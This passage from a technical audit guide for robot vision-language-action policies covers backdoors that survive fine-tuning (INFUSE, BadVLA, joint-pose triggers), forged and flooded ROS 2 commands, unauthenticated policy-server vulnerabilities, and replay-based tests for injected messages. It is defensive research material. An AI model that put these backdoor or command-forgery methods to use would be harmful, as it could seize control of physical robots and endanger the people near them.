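Three existing defences did not help. Removing up to 10 per cent of the network's neurons left the attack's success rate above 90 per cent. Compressing the images to half quality left the rate at 86 per cent and made the policy worse at its normal tasks. A defence designed to stop image-and-text models from learning backdoors during training lowered the rate by only 0.3 percentage points on average. Neither image compression nor the training defence is aimed at joint readings.

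A simpler option for this trigger is for the operator to use a separate program that would move the arm to a recorded starting pose before every task and block the task if the joints were anywhere else. A technician could then no longer activate the trigger by leaving the arm in the trigger pose, unless they could also edit the recorded starting pose.

### Why further training may not remove a backdoor

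People usually fine-tune a downloaded base model, meaning they train it further on recordings from their own robot. Anything harmful in the original model may remain afterward.

INFUSE puts the backdoor where fine-tuning changes the network least. Zhou and colleagues compared models before and after fine-tuning and found that the parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce actions and take in readings of the robot's body. They trained the backdoor into only the image and language parts, then fine-tuned the model on clean data, as a user would.

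They compare INFUSE with BadVLA, an earlier backdoor, using a score that combines two things. One is how much the trigger lowers success compared with a clean model, and the other is how well the policy does without the trigger. On LIBERO's Spatial suite, for example, INFUSE scores

(1 − 2.0/96.2) × (95.6/96.9) = 96.6 per cent

After clean fine-tuning, INFUSE averaged 95.3 per cent on LIBERO, compared with 31.7 per cent for BadVLA. The scores were 91.7 and 39.4 per cent in another simulator, SimplerEnv, and 79.8 and 36.6 per cent on a real Franka arm. These scores are not comparable with those of Guo and colleagues, who counted only failures with the trigger. Zhou and colleagues also measured failure at the original task. They trained the policy towards actions the attacker chose, but the score doesn't show whether the robot performed those actions.

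The joint-position trigger seems to be less durable. Guo and colleagues also proposed it as a watermark that would let a dataset's owner show that someone had trained a model on the data. The watermark survived light fine-tuning but faded as training went on. Neither team tried putting a joint-position trigger into the stable parts of a network. That might be harder, because the part that takes in body readings is among the parts that change most.

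So fine-tuning on clean data may weaken a backdoor, but an operator shouldn't count on it.

### What a matching hash shows

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the fingerprint, and in practice nobody can make a different file with the same one. If the hash of the robot's weights matches the one the developer published, nobody has altered the weights since the developer computed it. The auditor has to get the published hash from a place the attacker can't write to, because someone who can replace a file on a server may also be able to replace the hash listed beside it. A digital signature helps by showing that the holder of a particular key approved the file.

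A hash check can detect whether a file was swapped or edited after the developer computed the hash, but it cannot show whether the original model's responses are harmful. A base model with an INFUSE backdoor would match its published hash, because the poisoned file is the one the developer released.

Fine-tuning produces a new file with a new hash, so the operator can no longer check the robot's weights against the base model's hash, even though a backdoor from the base model may remain. The operator can instead record the source and hash of the base model, each dataset, the training code and the final weights. With these records, the operator can identify who could have installed a backdoor and find every affected robot if a dataset turns out to be poisoned, though the records don't show that every contributor was honest.

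Bühler and Schutera argue for such records in open-source robotics, where volunteers contribute much of the data. One collection from the LeRobot project had about 22,900 episodes. Poisoning it at the rate they used would take about 230 episodes, which an attacker could make by editing existing recordings. They say it is an open question whether the attack would work at that scale.

An auditor with access to the training data can also look for the poisoned episodes. Those in Bühler and Schutera should be easy to find, because nothing moves in the video and the action never changes. The reversed movements in State Backdoor would be harder to spot. If the attacker changed only the recorded actions, those actions would not match the arm's movement in the video, and a program could check for that, though nobody seems to have tested this. The check would not work against INFUSE, which recorded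 new demonstrations with the trigger object in the scene. Users of a base model may never see its training data.

There are too many possible triggers to test a finished policy for all of them. A six-joint arm with 180 positions per joint has about 34 trillion starting poses. A trigger probably works over a range of similar poses, so a tester would need far fewer trials, but a trigger could also be a word, an object or a combination of these. A test that finds nothing is therefore little evidence about triggers it didn't try.

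Tai recommends that the hashed record of a policy include its action-scaling numbers, which a hash of the weights alone does not cover. The record should also cover the software. In Trinh and colleagues' simulation, four runs of the same 200 episodes on two computers gave identical outcomes. They then rebuilt an earlier software environment from its saved setup instructions and corrected the one version difference they could identify, but three of 200 outcomes differed from the earlier results. When the robot's instruction contained the wrong names, nine of 200 differed. They could not say exactly which version of the policy's code they had used, because nobody had recorded it.

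Those differences are small, and no attacker caused them. But the researchers could not reproduce the setup exactly, even though they had the saved instructions and were looking for differences. An auditor who receives only a weights file and a matching hash knows much less about what the robot will run. The comparison should cover the weights, settings, code and library versions together, and the robot should repeat it each time it loads the policy, since someone could change a file after the audit.

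## Checking the path from the policy's output to the motors

Someone may change a command after the policy has computed it, so an operator can lose control of the arm even if they check every file each time the robot loads its policy. An attacker who can write motor commands can send the movement they want without searching for a misspelling that redirects the policy or planting a backdoor in its training data.

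A test of the model alone ends at the policy's output, so it misses any change made to an action after that point. In a simulated evaluation, the program usually passes each action directly to the simulated arm. A real installation may add a network link, messaging software and a controller, and the action can change at each of them.

The code that converts a network's output into movement can matter as much as the network. In *Phase-Conditioned Action Contracts for Auditable Microsurgical Control*, You, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated a needle that injects into the retina. They kept the trained network the same and changed only the conversion code. The new code blocked sideways movement once the needle was lined up and limited each step near the target. The share of procedures completed rose from 12.3 to 90.5 per cent. Someone who could edit that code could presumably also lower the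 completion rate.

### One action chunk on its way to the arm

Suppose SmolVLA runs on a remote server, controls an arm through the messaging software ROS 2, and has just computed a chunk of 50 actions. The table lists the stages the chunk passes through on its way to the motors. Other robots may combine some of these stages or add more.

| Stage | What happens | Who could change the actions |
|---|---|---|
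| Network output | the network produces 50 sets of scaled numbers | anyone who can alter the weights or the running program |
| Rescaling | stored statistics turn the numbers into physical units | anyone who can edit the statistics or the code |
| Policy server | the server packs the chunk into a reply | the server's administrators, and other programs with enough access |
| Network link | the reply travels to the robot | anyone on the route, if the link has no authentication |
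| Robot client | a program queues the actions and releases them one by one | anyone who can run code with that program's permissions |
| ROS 2 | each action travels to the controller | any program that can publish commands or alter them on the way |
| Controller | software applies limits and works out what each motor should do | anyone who can edit its settings or reach it by another route |
| Motor drives | electronics move the joints | anyone with access to the motor cables |

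The effect of one change can last much longer at some stages than at others. If the robot executes the whole chunk before it takes new pictures, someone who replaces the server's reply controls 50 actions, or about 1.7 seconds of movement at 30 actions a second. Someone who changes one ROS 2 message controls a single action, and the policy may correct the error after the next pictures arrive. The attacker would have to keep changing messages to overcome those corrections.

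An attacker who interferes before the policy's output is rescaled needs the stored statistics to work out which number produces which movement. After rescaling, the messages are in ordinary units such as metres and radians, so the robot's manual may be enough.

### How ROS 2 passes messages

The Robot Operating System (ROS) is a set of libraries and tools rather than an operating system, and ROS 2 is its second major version. Developers use it to build a robot's software from many small programs called nodes. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) compares nodes to neurons, with data passing between them from the sensors to the motors.

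Every node subscribed to a topic receives a copy of what other nodes publish there. For example, a policy node might publish arm commands to a topic that the controller subscribes to. The publisher doesn't need a list of subscribers, so a developer can add a recorder or replace a camera without rewriting the other nodes.

ROS 2 normally delivers these messages through a standard called the Data Distribution Service (DDS). When a node starts, DDS announces it on the network and finds other nodes that use the same topics. According to *Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets* (Gonzales, Liesdyanto and colleagues, 2026), DDS with standard settings does not require nodes to prove their identity or encrypt their messages. Another computer on the same network may therefore be able to read a robot's commands or publish its own.

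SROS2 uses optional DDS features for authentication and encryption. Gonzales and colleagues argue that these features slow control loops on small onboard computers. They did not measure the slowdown, so an operator should measure it on the actual robot before deciding to leave the features off.

Without these protections, an attacker could add a node that publishes false commands. If the real policy is still publishing, the controller receives both sets of commands, and the arm may jerk between them. An attacker between the policy and the controller can avoid this by replacing each real command before it arrives.

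### Altered velocity commands

Gonzales and colleagues tested that kind of replacement on a TurtleBot3 Burger, a small wheeled robot. Another computer sent it a forward speed and a turning speed 50 times a second over Wi-Fi. The researchers redirected this traffic through their own computer, replaced the speeds with values they chose, and sent the messages on to the robot.

The paper reports how often the defences detected the attack, but not how closely the robot followed the false speeds. The robot probably followed them, since the messages had the expected format and it did not check who had written them. If so, commands from outside did reach the robot, though no VLA policy was involved.

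Ordinary network measurements did not reveal the attack. Jitter, the variation in packet arrival times, stayed almost the same, and packet loss moved slightly in both directions. The researchers therefore added a timing watermark. The sending computer shifted each command by a random amount drawn from a bell curve, and software on the robot checked whether the gaps between commands still had the expected distribution. It used a statistic called kurtosis:

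K = m₄ / m₂²

Here m₂ is the average squared difference from the mean gap, and m₄ is the average of the fourth powers of those differences. A bell curve has a K of 3. The attacker's program handled some messages more slowly than others. Because of the fourth power, a few long delays can raise K sharply even if they barely change the average jitter. The software raised an alarm if K fell below 2.0 or rose above 4.5.

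The watermark detected the attack in all 20 tests and raised one false alarm in 20 tests without an attack. With so few tests, the true detection rate could still be only about 86 per cent. The software examined 250 gaps at a time, or about five seconds of driving, so the robot might execute many false commands before an alarm. If each test without an attack covered one such window, there would be about one false alarm every 100 seconds.

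Commands normally left 20 milliseconds apart, and the random shift had a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds. If the shift followed a true bell curve, about 16 per cent of the gaps would be negative, meaning a command would have to leave before the previous one. The sender must have handled these cases differently, but the paper does not explain how.

A faster attacking program might disturb the timing less. The watermark would also miss false commands from the sending computer, because their timing would be normal. A separate monitor compared the network's addresses with a stored list and detected the redirection within seconds in all ten tests. That check covers only this way of redirecting traffic. Authenticating each message would be a more direct defence against changes on the network, because it would not depend on how quickly the attacker works.

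### Flooding without a chosen command

Gonzales and colleagues also disrupted the robot without changing any velocity commands. They flooded it with network traffic in two ways, and in another test sent forged messages that disconnected it from the Wi-Fi.

| Attack | Jitter, normal and attacked | Packet loss, normal and attacked | Effect on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood of echo requests ("pings") | 0.5–0.6 ms; 3.0–10.0 ms | 0.02–0.08%; 0.4–1.6% | long turns and late steering |
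| Flood of connection requests | 0.5–0.8 ms; 5.6–6.6 ms | 0.02–0.04%; 0.08–0.4% | frequent complete stops |
| Forged disconnection messages | no measurement possible | no measurement possible | lost its link and left its path |

At 50 commands a second, a 1.6 per cent loss is less than one command a second, so packet loss alone probably doesn't explain the long turns. The researchers attribute the stops to delays in processing the velocity commands. They measured jitter and loss with separate test traffic, so the commands may have had different jitter and loss.

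The watermark's random shifts have a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, which is larger than the jitter from either flood. An operator would have to check that the watermark doesn't make the robot drive badly, and Gonzales and colleagues do not report testing this.

Both floods disrupted the robot, but the traffic contained no speed or direction for it to follow. An attacker might learn that one flood tends to stop the robot and the other makes it turn wide, and choose between them. That would not be enough to send the robot to a chosen place, and the researchers did not test whether either effect was reliable enough to use this way.

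In the disconnection test, the robot left its elliptical path when commands stopped arriving, which suggests that it kept moving at its last commanded speed. A robot keeps moving if its controller continues to apply an old velocity command, whereas an old position command usually holds an arm still. Auditors should disconnect the link during a supervised test and record what the robot does.

A common protection is a timer that stops the robot if no new command arrives within a fraction of a second. Switching off the motors could make a walking robot fall, so its timer may have to start a controlled stop instead.

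### What researchers found in Unitree robots

Unitree is a Chinese company that makes four-legged and humanoid robots. Two security assessments of its products found weaknesses in authentication and encryption. A VLA policy installed on one of these robots would depend on the same surrounding software, though neither assessment studied VLA policies.

*Beyond Model Jailbreak* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes ten weaknesses in the four-legged Go2 robot. Some encryption keys were fixed in the software, a login password never changed, and at least one connection did not properly check the identity of the computer at the other end. A local relay service also accepted forged commands. Only one of the weaknesses in the paper's summary concerned the language model, which did not apply its safety rules consistently across languages.

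The relay matters most for outside commands because a forged command sent through it might bypass the language model and reach the robot's movement software.

Mayoral-Vilches, of the security company Alias Robotics, examined Unitree's G1 humanoid. Its configuration files had two layers of encryption, but the keys were static, so the protection could fail if someone recovered them. The robot also sent sound, images and movement data to outside servers without clear notice or consent. This is primarily a data leak and doesn't show that anyone could send commands to the robot, but an auditor should still check what each connection accepts.

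These studies cover particular products and don't show how common the same faults are elsewhere. Huang and colleagues argue that the problems reflect wider industry practices, which is plausible, but confirming it would require assessments of other manufacturers. In 2025, Mayoral-Vilches quoted a review that had found no major publicly documented cyberattack on a humanoid robot. So there is strong evidence that some commercial robots have had serious weaknesses, but little evidence about how often attackers exploit them.

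### When the policy runs on another computer

Large policies often need a more powerful computer than the robot can carry, so they run on a policy server. The connection between the server and the robot transmits both the policy's inputs and its outputs.

*Nautilus* (Jin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses this arrangement for simulators and real robots. Each policy runs in a container (an isolated software environment) and communicates through a WebSocket (a two-way network connection that stays open). ROS 2 and the fastest sensor data stay on the robot's side. The policy's main function takes an observation and returns actions. The robot's interface has functions to reset, get an observation, apply an action and stop safely.

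The shared connection makes it easier to move a policy from a simulator to a robot. Jin and colleagues deployed π0.5 on a Franka arm without changing the policy's code, although the released version needed further training to solve their real-world task. They used the same kind of connection for a walking policy on Unitree's H1 humanoid.

A link that was harmless with a simulated arm can cause injury once a real arm is attached, so the auditor has to reassess it. Before a run, Nautilus compares the observation names and action shapes that each side expects. This can catch an incompatible policy, but a false action with the right shape would pass.

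The robot and the server need to verify each other's identity. A robot that doesn't verify the server may accept actions from an impostor, and a server that doesn't verify the robot could let a stranger send it false observations or change which policy it runs.

GCVE's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source robotics library. In versions up to 0.5.1, LeRobot's policy server and robot client exchanged data without authentication or encryption, and unpacked it with a Python tool that can run code hidden in the data. An attacker who could reach either program over the network could therefore run their own code on that program's computer.

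Running code on the robot's computer is worse than changing one action chunk because, with enough permissions, the code could send motor commands, replace the policy's weights or edit the logs. According to its record, the flaw has severity scores of 9.3 and 9.8 out of 10 on two versions of the standard scale, and a working demonstration exists. But a forecast in the same entry, dated 30 September 2026, puts the chance of exploitation at just under 1 per cent, so the high severity scores don't mean that attacks are common.

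It is unclear whether the current version fixes the flaw. VulnCheck, which published the record, says in its advisory *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* that a fix was planned for version 0.6.0. Hugging Face's July 2026 announcement, *LeRobot v0.6.0*, mentions neither the flaw nor a fix. It also tells users who need an older model, GR00T N1.5, to stay on version 0.5.1, which has the flaw. For those users, the minimum precaution is to keep the policy server and robot client off any network that strangers can reach.

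NVIDIA's GR00T software has had similar problems. In August 2025, Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Isaac-GR00T secure_server Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2025) reported that a remote attacker could bypass authentication in the "secure_server" function. NVIDIA issued an update. The next day, a researcher reported another authentication bypass in the same function, which Zero Day Initiative published in December along with a second update. The timing suggests the first fix was incomplete, though neither advisory states this.

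In December, Zero Day Initiative also published a flaw in the part of GR00T that unpacks received data. The flaw, which has a severity score of 9.8, let remote attackers run code with full control of the computer. An auditor therefore has to record the installed version and test whether authentication works, since the name "secure_server" doesn't guarantee that it does.

### Replaying the commands

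An auditor can use command replay to check whether someone changed an action after the policy computed it. The auditor recomputes each command from the logged inputs and compares it with the command the robot received.

You and colleagues used it to audit their simulated needle. At each step, their policy read 48 numbers describing the needle and the procedure, and produced five numbers. Ordinary code then turned those five numbers into a movement. The chain had four values:

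b → b̄ → a → s

The network's raw output was b. A correction near the target changed b to b̄. Fixed rules then removed forbidden movements and applied limits to give a, and a final conversion turned a into the physical command s. The log recorded all four values, along with the observation, the stage of the procedure and the settings.

The audit program recomputed b, b̄, a and s in order from the logged observation and stage, using a frozen copy of the network, its input scaling and its settings. Each later step used the recomputed value from the step before, because using the logged value could have hidden an earlier error. All 96,350 recomputed commands matched the logged ones exactly.

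The researchers also switched off one rule at a time and recomputed the command. The command changed in the predicted direction in 1,996 cases where the rule should have mattered, and stayed the same in all 3,139 cases where the rule should have made no difference. These checks help show that the rules in the log affected the commands.

More detailed logs made faults easier to locate. The researchers created 2,496 artificial rule violations and tried to identify the broken rule in each. They identified it in none of the cases from the outcome of the procedure alone, in 44.2 per cent from the final action, and in all of them from the full log. No attacker was trying to hide these violations, so the last figure would probably be lower in a real attack.

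A VLA policy needs a larger log. It must contain the images exactly as they reached the network, because ordinary video compression changes pixels, along with the text tokens, the body readings, the starting noise and the software versions. For a policy that produces chunks, the log must also record which chunk each command came from and its place in the queue.

A large network's output may be difficult to reproduce exactly, since different processors can round numbers slightly differently. The auditor could allow a small measured tolerance for that output but require an exact match for the simpler calculations after it. A tolerance across the whole chain would give an attacker more room to make small changes.

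It also matters where the commands are logged, because a log on the sending computer misses changes made on the network. Suppose a policy tells a wheeled robot to drive at 0.10 metres a second, and an attacker on the network changes this to 0.20. The sending computer's log still contains 0.10, which matches the replay, so an auditor who checks only that log finds nothing wrong. The change shows up if the robot's controller also logs the commands it receives. The simulation by You et al. did not test this, because it had no network link between the policy and a physical controller.

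Even a perfect match leaves several attacks undetected. If someone replaced a camera image before the robot logged it, the replay would use the false image and produce the same command. In the needle study, a false report of the procedure's stage would have the same effect. The replay also wouldn't reveal a backdoor in the weights, because it uses the same weights. Detecting these attacks requires checking the inputs and the policy's origin.

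Replay can also miss a command that arrived by a route the robot does not log. If the controller accepts both radio and ROS 2 messages, the log has to cover both. The auditor should also compare commands with measured joint movements, since a motor may move without a logged command or fail to carry out a correct one. Time stamps are necessary because a correct command can be dangerous if it arrives late.

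An attacker who can edit the log can make a false command look correct, and the LeRobot flaw could give an attacker that access on the robot's computer. A separate recorder close to the motors would be harder to tamper with, especially if it accepts no connections from the robot's main network. It could include a hash of the previous entry in each new one and regularly send the latest hash to another computer, so that later edits could be detected. The hashes would not help if the attacker controlled the recorder from the start, because the false entries would have valid hashes.

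## Testing whether an injected command changes the action, and reporting the result

Command replay can show that someone changed a command in the past, but an auditor has to send a message to find out whether it could change the next command. In the basic method, called a paired replay, the auditor runs the robot's software twice on the same recorded data, once with an added message and once without, and compares the network's inputs and outputs between the runs. Most of the work is making sure that the message is the only difference between the two runs.

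### Setting up a paired replay

The auditor chooses one entry point from the input table, such as a network topic, and prepares a marker message for it. A marker is harmless text that appears nowhere else in the system, so a search of the logs will find any copy of it. The message must be in the format the receiving program expects, because a program may discard a malformed message but accept a proper one. The auditor should also confirm that the marker arrived, because if a firewall dropped it, the replay did not test the receiving program.

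The recorded data should enter the pipeline as early as the software allows, for example as raw messages from the camera driver. Feeding recorded tensors straight into the network would skip the code that might read the marker.

Each run has to start from the same internal state, including any image history, learned memory, queued actions and saved settings. Both runs also have to use the same camera frames. If the policy picks up frame 212 in one run and frame 213 in the other, the images will differ for a reason unrelated to the marker. A replay program can prevent this by holding each frame until the policy has finished with the one before. Holding frames also hides any delay the message causes, so the auditor has to look for delays on the working robot.

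Policies such as SmolVLA and π0.5 start from random noise, so both runs need the same noise. Setting the same random seed is usually enough, but it can fail if the program that receives the marker draws a random number, for example to label a log entry. The policy then gets later numbers in the sequence, and its action changes. This is a real effect of the message, although an attacker would have little control over it. To detect it, the auditor should record the noise along with the other inputs, then repeat the replay with the saved noise to see whether the message changed anything else.

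Every recording needs at least three runs, two without the marker and one with it. The two plain runs show how much the output varies when nothing has changed. Rounding alone can cause small differences. The auditor should shuffle the order of the runs, in case something unrelated drifts during the day.

### Comparing tensors before actions

The auditor first compares the tensors that reached the network in the two runs, byte for byte. If the marker changed any of them, the auditor works back to the earliest point where the runs differ, which should be close to the code that read the message. This works even if the marker's text never reaches the prompt, for example when any incoming message switches the program to a backup instruction.

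If the tensors match, the actions should match, apart from the variation between the plain runs. A larger difference means something outside the recorded inputs changed, such as the weights in memory or the code that rescales the output.

If the tensors differ, the auditor needs to know how far the action moved. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causality-aware Infer-diagnose-refine Framework for Test-time Modality Adaptation in VLA Models*, used a simple measure to study how much policies rely on their cameras. They replaced one input with zeros and calculated

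E = ‖a − a₀‖₂

where a is the normal action and a₀ is the action with the zeroed input. The double bars mean the size of the difference: square the change in each number, add the squares and take the square root. A marker test can use the same formula, with the action from the marked run in place of a₀. But a single total can hide the change that matters. Opening the gripper may alter only one number out of seven, so the auditor should also compare each number separately, in physical units, over the whole action chunk.

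An auditor can't reuse a threshold from another installation. When Zhang, Wu and colleagues tested a policy called X-VLA on LIBERO, zeroing the images changed the action by 0.67 on average and zeroing the body readings changed it by 1.59, so the images accounted for 29.6 per cent of the combined change. In a simulation of a Google robot, their share was 93.4 per cent. The two benchmarks use different robots and scenes, so the cause of the difference is unclear. The auditor should set the threshold from plain runs of the robot under test, before sending the marker.

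Comparing actions can reveal an effect that doesn't show in the task's outcome. *Encoded but Not in Control* reports that when the instruction named a different visible object, the policies still mostly picked up the original one, but the actions predicted at intermediate layers responded to the new words. An auditor who recorded only which object the arm picked up could conclude that the text had no effect.

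### Letting the robot act

In a replay, the images come from a recording, so the robot's actions can't change the next image. Liu and colleagues point out that on a working robot, a small error at one step may change the next observation and grow over a long task.

A replay also misses any effect a message has by changing what the camera sees. Suppose the arm has a status lamp that turns red when a message arrives, and the overhead camera can see it. On the working robot, the message reaches the policy through the camera image. In a replay, the images show the lamp as it was when they were recorded, so the test doesn't detect this effect.

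The auditor therefore needs closed-loop trials, in which the robot acts and receives fresh images. The auditor resets the objects to the same starting positions, runs the task with and without the message in random order, and records the arm's path and the final scene. If scoring the result takes judgement, the scorer shouldn't know which runs included the message. A physical arm should move slowly during the trials, with nobody in reach and someone at the stop button. The auditor can no longer expect identical tensors, because two pictures of a real room are never exactly the same.

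In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) ranked the inputs of OpenVLA-OFT by how much replacing each one changed the next action, and again by how much it changed the final result when the robot carried on (the closed-loop ranking). When they replaced the highest-ranked inputs and reran the tasks, the loss of success was larger with the closed-loop ranking, 0.81 against 0.67 on their scale. So the size of the immediate change in action is only a rough guide to what the task depends on.

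Deviations can also grow during a task. For one group of inputs, replacing the input early in the task moved the robot's hand an average of 2.4 centimetres off its usual path, and the gap later widened to 10.5 centimetres. Sometimes the robot still finished the task by a different path, so the auditor should record the path as well as the outcome.

A marker names nothing, so it can't show whether a message works as a command. To test that, the auditor has to send at least two messages with different content, such as one naming the stove and one naming the plate.

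### A control that the policy can't ignore

A test that finds no effect is weak evidence unless it could have detected one. The auditor therefore needs a positive control, a change known to alter the action. Changing the instruction may not work as this control, because many policies act the same way when the instruction changes.

In *Restoring Linguistic Grounding in VLA Models via Train-Free Attention Recalibration*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called ICBench from 30 LIBERO tasks. They kept each scene the same and made the instruction impossible, for example by asking for a white bowl when the only bowls were black, or by replacing "on" with "under". They ran every version of every task 50 times with π0, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT. The policies still completed the original task in 76.4 to 99.8 per cent of runs, depending on the suite and the type of change, compared with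 95.8 to 98.8 per cent when given the correct instruction.

An auditor using one of these changes as a control would probably see no change in the robot's action and might blame the test equipment. But the results don't prove that the policies ignore language, because a person asked for the white bowl in a kitchen with only a black one might well bring the black one.

The LIBERO-CF tests in *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) avoid this ambiguity by asking for a different task that is possible in the same scene. Averaged over the four suites, OpenVLA-OFT did the new task in 0.4 per cent of runs and the task it had learned for that scene in 78.6 per cent. For π0.5, the figures were 13.2 and 60.9 per cent. The policies had little or no training on the new tasks, so some failures reflect a lack of skill, but that doesn't explain why they so often did the old task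 instead.

Fang and colleagues also ran the ordinary LIBERO tasks with no instruction. Each cell in the table gives the percentage success rate with the instruction, then without it.

| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6; 83.2 | 98.4; 98.2 | 97.9; 10.0 | 94.5; 85.0 |
| π0 | 96.8; 28.0 | 98.8; 26.8 | 95.8; 3.4 | 85.2; 15.6 |
| π0.5 | 98.8; 68.2 | 98.2; 56.6 | 98.0; 10.2 | 92.4; 71.6 |

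OpenVLA-OFT hardly needs the instruction in the Object suite, but all three policies need it in the Goal suite, where one scene serves ten tasks. The table also helps explain the ICBench results. On the Spatial suite, π0 succeeded in about 90 per cent or more of runs with an impossible instruction, but in only 28 per cent with none. It clearly uses the text, so the wrong colour or preposition was probably too small a change to affect its actions.

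When a policy ignores its instruction, the cause may be the tasks as much as the policy. *LangForce* (2026) describes a policy trained without any instructions. It succeeded in 44.6 per cent of runs on 24 tasks in a kitchen benchmark, against 47.8 per cent for the same design with instructions. If each scene has only one likely task, training does little to make a policy use the instruction.

A good language control therefore needs a scene with at least two tasks that the policy can already do, and an instruction that specifies which one to do. *InstructMove* (2026) presents a benchmark in which each scene allows several actions and the instruction fits only one. For a policy fine-tuned on LIBERO's Goal suite, the auditor could first check that the arm reliably puts the bowl both on the stove and on the plate, then switch the instruction between those two tasks.

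Dong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Language Matter?*, translated LIBERO's task instructions into ten languages and found that the instruction's influence varied a lot from one step to another. Changing the destination after the arm has released the bowl may have no effect on any policy, so the auditor should try both the control and the marker at several points in the task.

Changing the image is usually a more reliable control. *LA4VLA* (2026) reports that replacing the current image with another from the same scene disrupted a policy's predicted actions. An auditor could use an image in which the bowl is ten centimetres to the left. This control shows that the replay can detect a changed action, but not that it would detect a message arriving through a channel such as a text field.

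For that, the auditor can make a test copy of the software and connect the entry point to the prompt, which may take only one line of code. The replay should then report changed tensors in every marked run. If it doesn't, the test is faulty.

### Measuring reliance on an input

Once the auditor knows that the policy reads an input, replacing that input can show how much the robot depends on it and when. The two studies below replaced inputs that the policies were known to read, and neither involved an attacker's message.

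Kim and Park divided one successful run of each of 30 LIBERO tasks into three to six phases, at points where the arm's movements changed. In each phase, they treated each camera, the body readings and the instruction as separate blocks of information, so a task with four phases had 16 blocks. They started with every block replaced, then restored the blocks one at a time in random order and reran the task after each step. They measured each block's importance by the average change in success when it was restored.

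They used 128 random orders per task. With 16 blocks, that takes 128 × 17 = 2,176 simulated runs per task, which would be impractical on a physical arm. An auditor interested in one field could replace that field in one phase at a time, which would take far fewer runs.

The most important input changed from one phase to the next in 25 of the 30 tasks. In the Goal suite, the instruction mattered most near the start. In the Spatial suite, the wrist camera was important early and the body readings later. An auditor who altered a body reading only at the start of a Spatial task might therefore underestimate its effect on the robot's actions.

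The replacement value also affects the result. Kim and Park mainly replaced the image and body readings with averages and the instruction with an empty string. When they repeated the analysis with grey, blurred and noisy images, the order of importance stayed fairly similar, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.82, but the size of the effects changed. They tested only OpenVLA-OFT, in simulation, and measured each task against a single successful run.

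*ReViP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested π0's reliance on body readings on a real arm. The arm had to pick up a cup and put it down at a goal. The researchers closed the gripper too early, so the body readings suggested the arm was holding the cup while the cameras showed it wasn't.

| Body readings | Went on to the goal without the cup | Went back for the cup | Success in normal use |
|---|---|---|---|
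| normal | 46 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 70% |
| set to zero | 17 of 50 | 33 of 50 | 40% |

The policy relied on the readings, even when they led it to carry on without the cup. Someone who forged the gripper reading might cause the same behaviour, but the experiment didn't test this because the gripper really was closed.

The fall from 70 to 40 per cent may exaggerate how much π0 needs its body readings. Zero is itself a reading, and it may describe a pose that the arm was never in. π0 had also learned its task with the readings available. When Zhao and colleagues trained π0.5 without body readings from the start, they found only a small loss, though that was a different policy in a simulator. Zeroing an input is still a good way to show that the policy reads it.

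### What a run of failures shows

Suppose the auditor runs 30 closed-loop trials with a message naming the plate, and the bowl never ends up there. The message could still work some of the time. If it works with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

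(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials with no success | One-sided 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. A single success in 30 trials raises the limit to 14.9 per cent.

These limits are less reassuring than they look, because an attacker can try repeatedly. If the true rate is at the upper limit, an attacker who makes as many attempts as the auditor did has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A limit of 3 per cent might be acceptable if an attacker could send the message only once a year, but it is far too high if they could send it every second.

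The trials must also be independent and resemble the conditions of use. Thirty replays of one recording with one seed amount to about one trial, so the auditor should vary the objects' positions, the lighting and the noise. Even then, the limit applies only to the messages tested. An attacker who searches for an effective wording, as Puthumanaillam and colleagues did, may find one that works far more often than the auditor's.

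Testing many entry points also makes false alarms more likely. If the auditor tests 20 that have no effect, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64 per cent. The auditor should repeat any positive test with new trials before reporting the result.

### Identical tensors and rarely used code

If the input tensors, weights, noise and stored memory were the same in both runs, the message could not have changed the policy's action, even if the network had a backdoor that responded to the marker. There is therefore no success rate to estimate, and the claim is stronger than one based on a series of failed attempts.

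But it covers only the configuration and situations that the auditor replayed, which is less than noninterference requires. The program might read the field only when a camera has failed, the battery is low, or a message begins with a particular word.

Running more replays doesn't rule out a command that takes effect only under a rare condition. A thousand matching pairs put the chance of an effect below 0.3 per cent only if that condition arises by chance, and an attacker who can block the camera can produce it whenever they like. So the auditor still has to trace the program's rarely used branches and force the program into each one during a replay. These replays also check the trace, since a person reading the code can overlook a line.

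### One audit from start to finish

The robot and all the figures in this example are invented. An arm in a canteen kitchen puts a bowl on either the stove or a plate, and its operator has fine-tuned the policy on both tasks. The auditor examines three entry points that the policy's description doesn't mention:

- a maintenance topic, which carries text messages from the company that services the robot
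- a battery level, which an engineer added to the body readings as an eighth number
- a shift note, which kitchen staff type on a tablet

The auditor records hashes of the weights, code, libraries and settings, then records 40 ordinary runs and selects 200 policy calls, five from each run, spread over the task. The auditor does two plain replays of each call. The tensors match every time, and the commanded hand positions differ by at most 0.02 millimetres, so the auditor sets the threshold at 0.1 millimetres and counts any change in the gripper command as an effect.

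The auditor next runs two controls. Changing "stove" to "plate" in the instruction moves the action past the threshold in 188 of the 200 calls. In the other 12, the arm has already let go of the bowl. For the second control, the auditor makes a test copy of the software that adds the maintenance message to the prompt, and the replay shows changed tensors in all 200 marked runs. Both controls work, so the auditor returns to the original software and tests the three entry points. The battery field accepts only a number, so the auditor uses its lowest and highest values instead of a text marker.

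| Entry point | Calls with changed tensors | Calls with changed actions | Bowl on the plate after a "stove" instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance topic | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 0 of 30 |
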